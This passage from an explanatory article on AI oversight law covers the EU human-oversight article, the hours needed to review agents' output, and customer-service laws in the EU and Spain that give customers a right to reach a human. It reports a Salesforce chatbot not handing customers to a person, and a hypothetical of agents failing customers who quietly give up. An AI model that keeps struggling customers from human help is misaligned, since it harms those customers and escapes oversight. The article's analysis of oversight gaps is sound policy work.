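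The article gives people the power to step in but doesn't specify when a system must ask them to. A system that never asked a question could comply if its overseers had the means to notice problems and stop it. This is hard when one person supervises many agents. Hochstein notes that an engineer at Anthropic would need 424 hours to read what their agents produce in a 168-hour week. Most coding agents and shopping chatbots also fall outside the high-risk category.

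Customer-service laws give customers a more direct way to reach a person. Under EU Directive 2023/2673, which applies from June 2026, people arranging financial services online with a seller that uses a tool such as a chatbot can ask for a human before they sign a contract. After signing, they can do so only in justified cases. Spain's customer-service law of December 2025 gives customers of large companies and basic services a broader right to speak to a person.

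Such laws help customers who ask for a person and don't get one, as happened on Salesforce's help site, but do less for customers who never ask. In the earlier example of 100 difficult conversations, they would protect the 30 customers who asked for a person but not the 40 who gave up without saying so. To help those 40, a law or contract would have to require the agent to offer a person when it was failing, and someone would have to audit whether it did.
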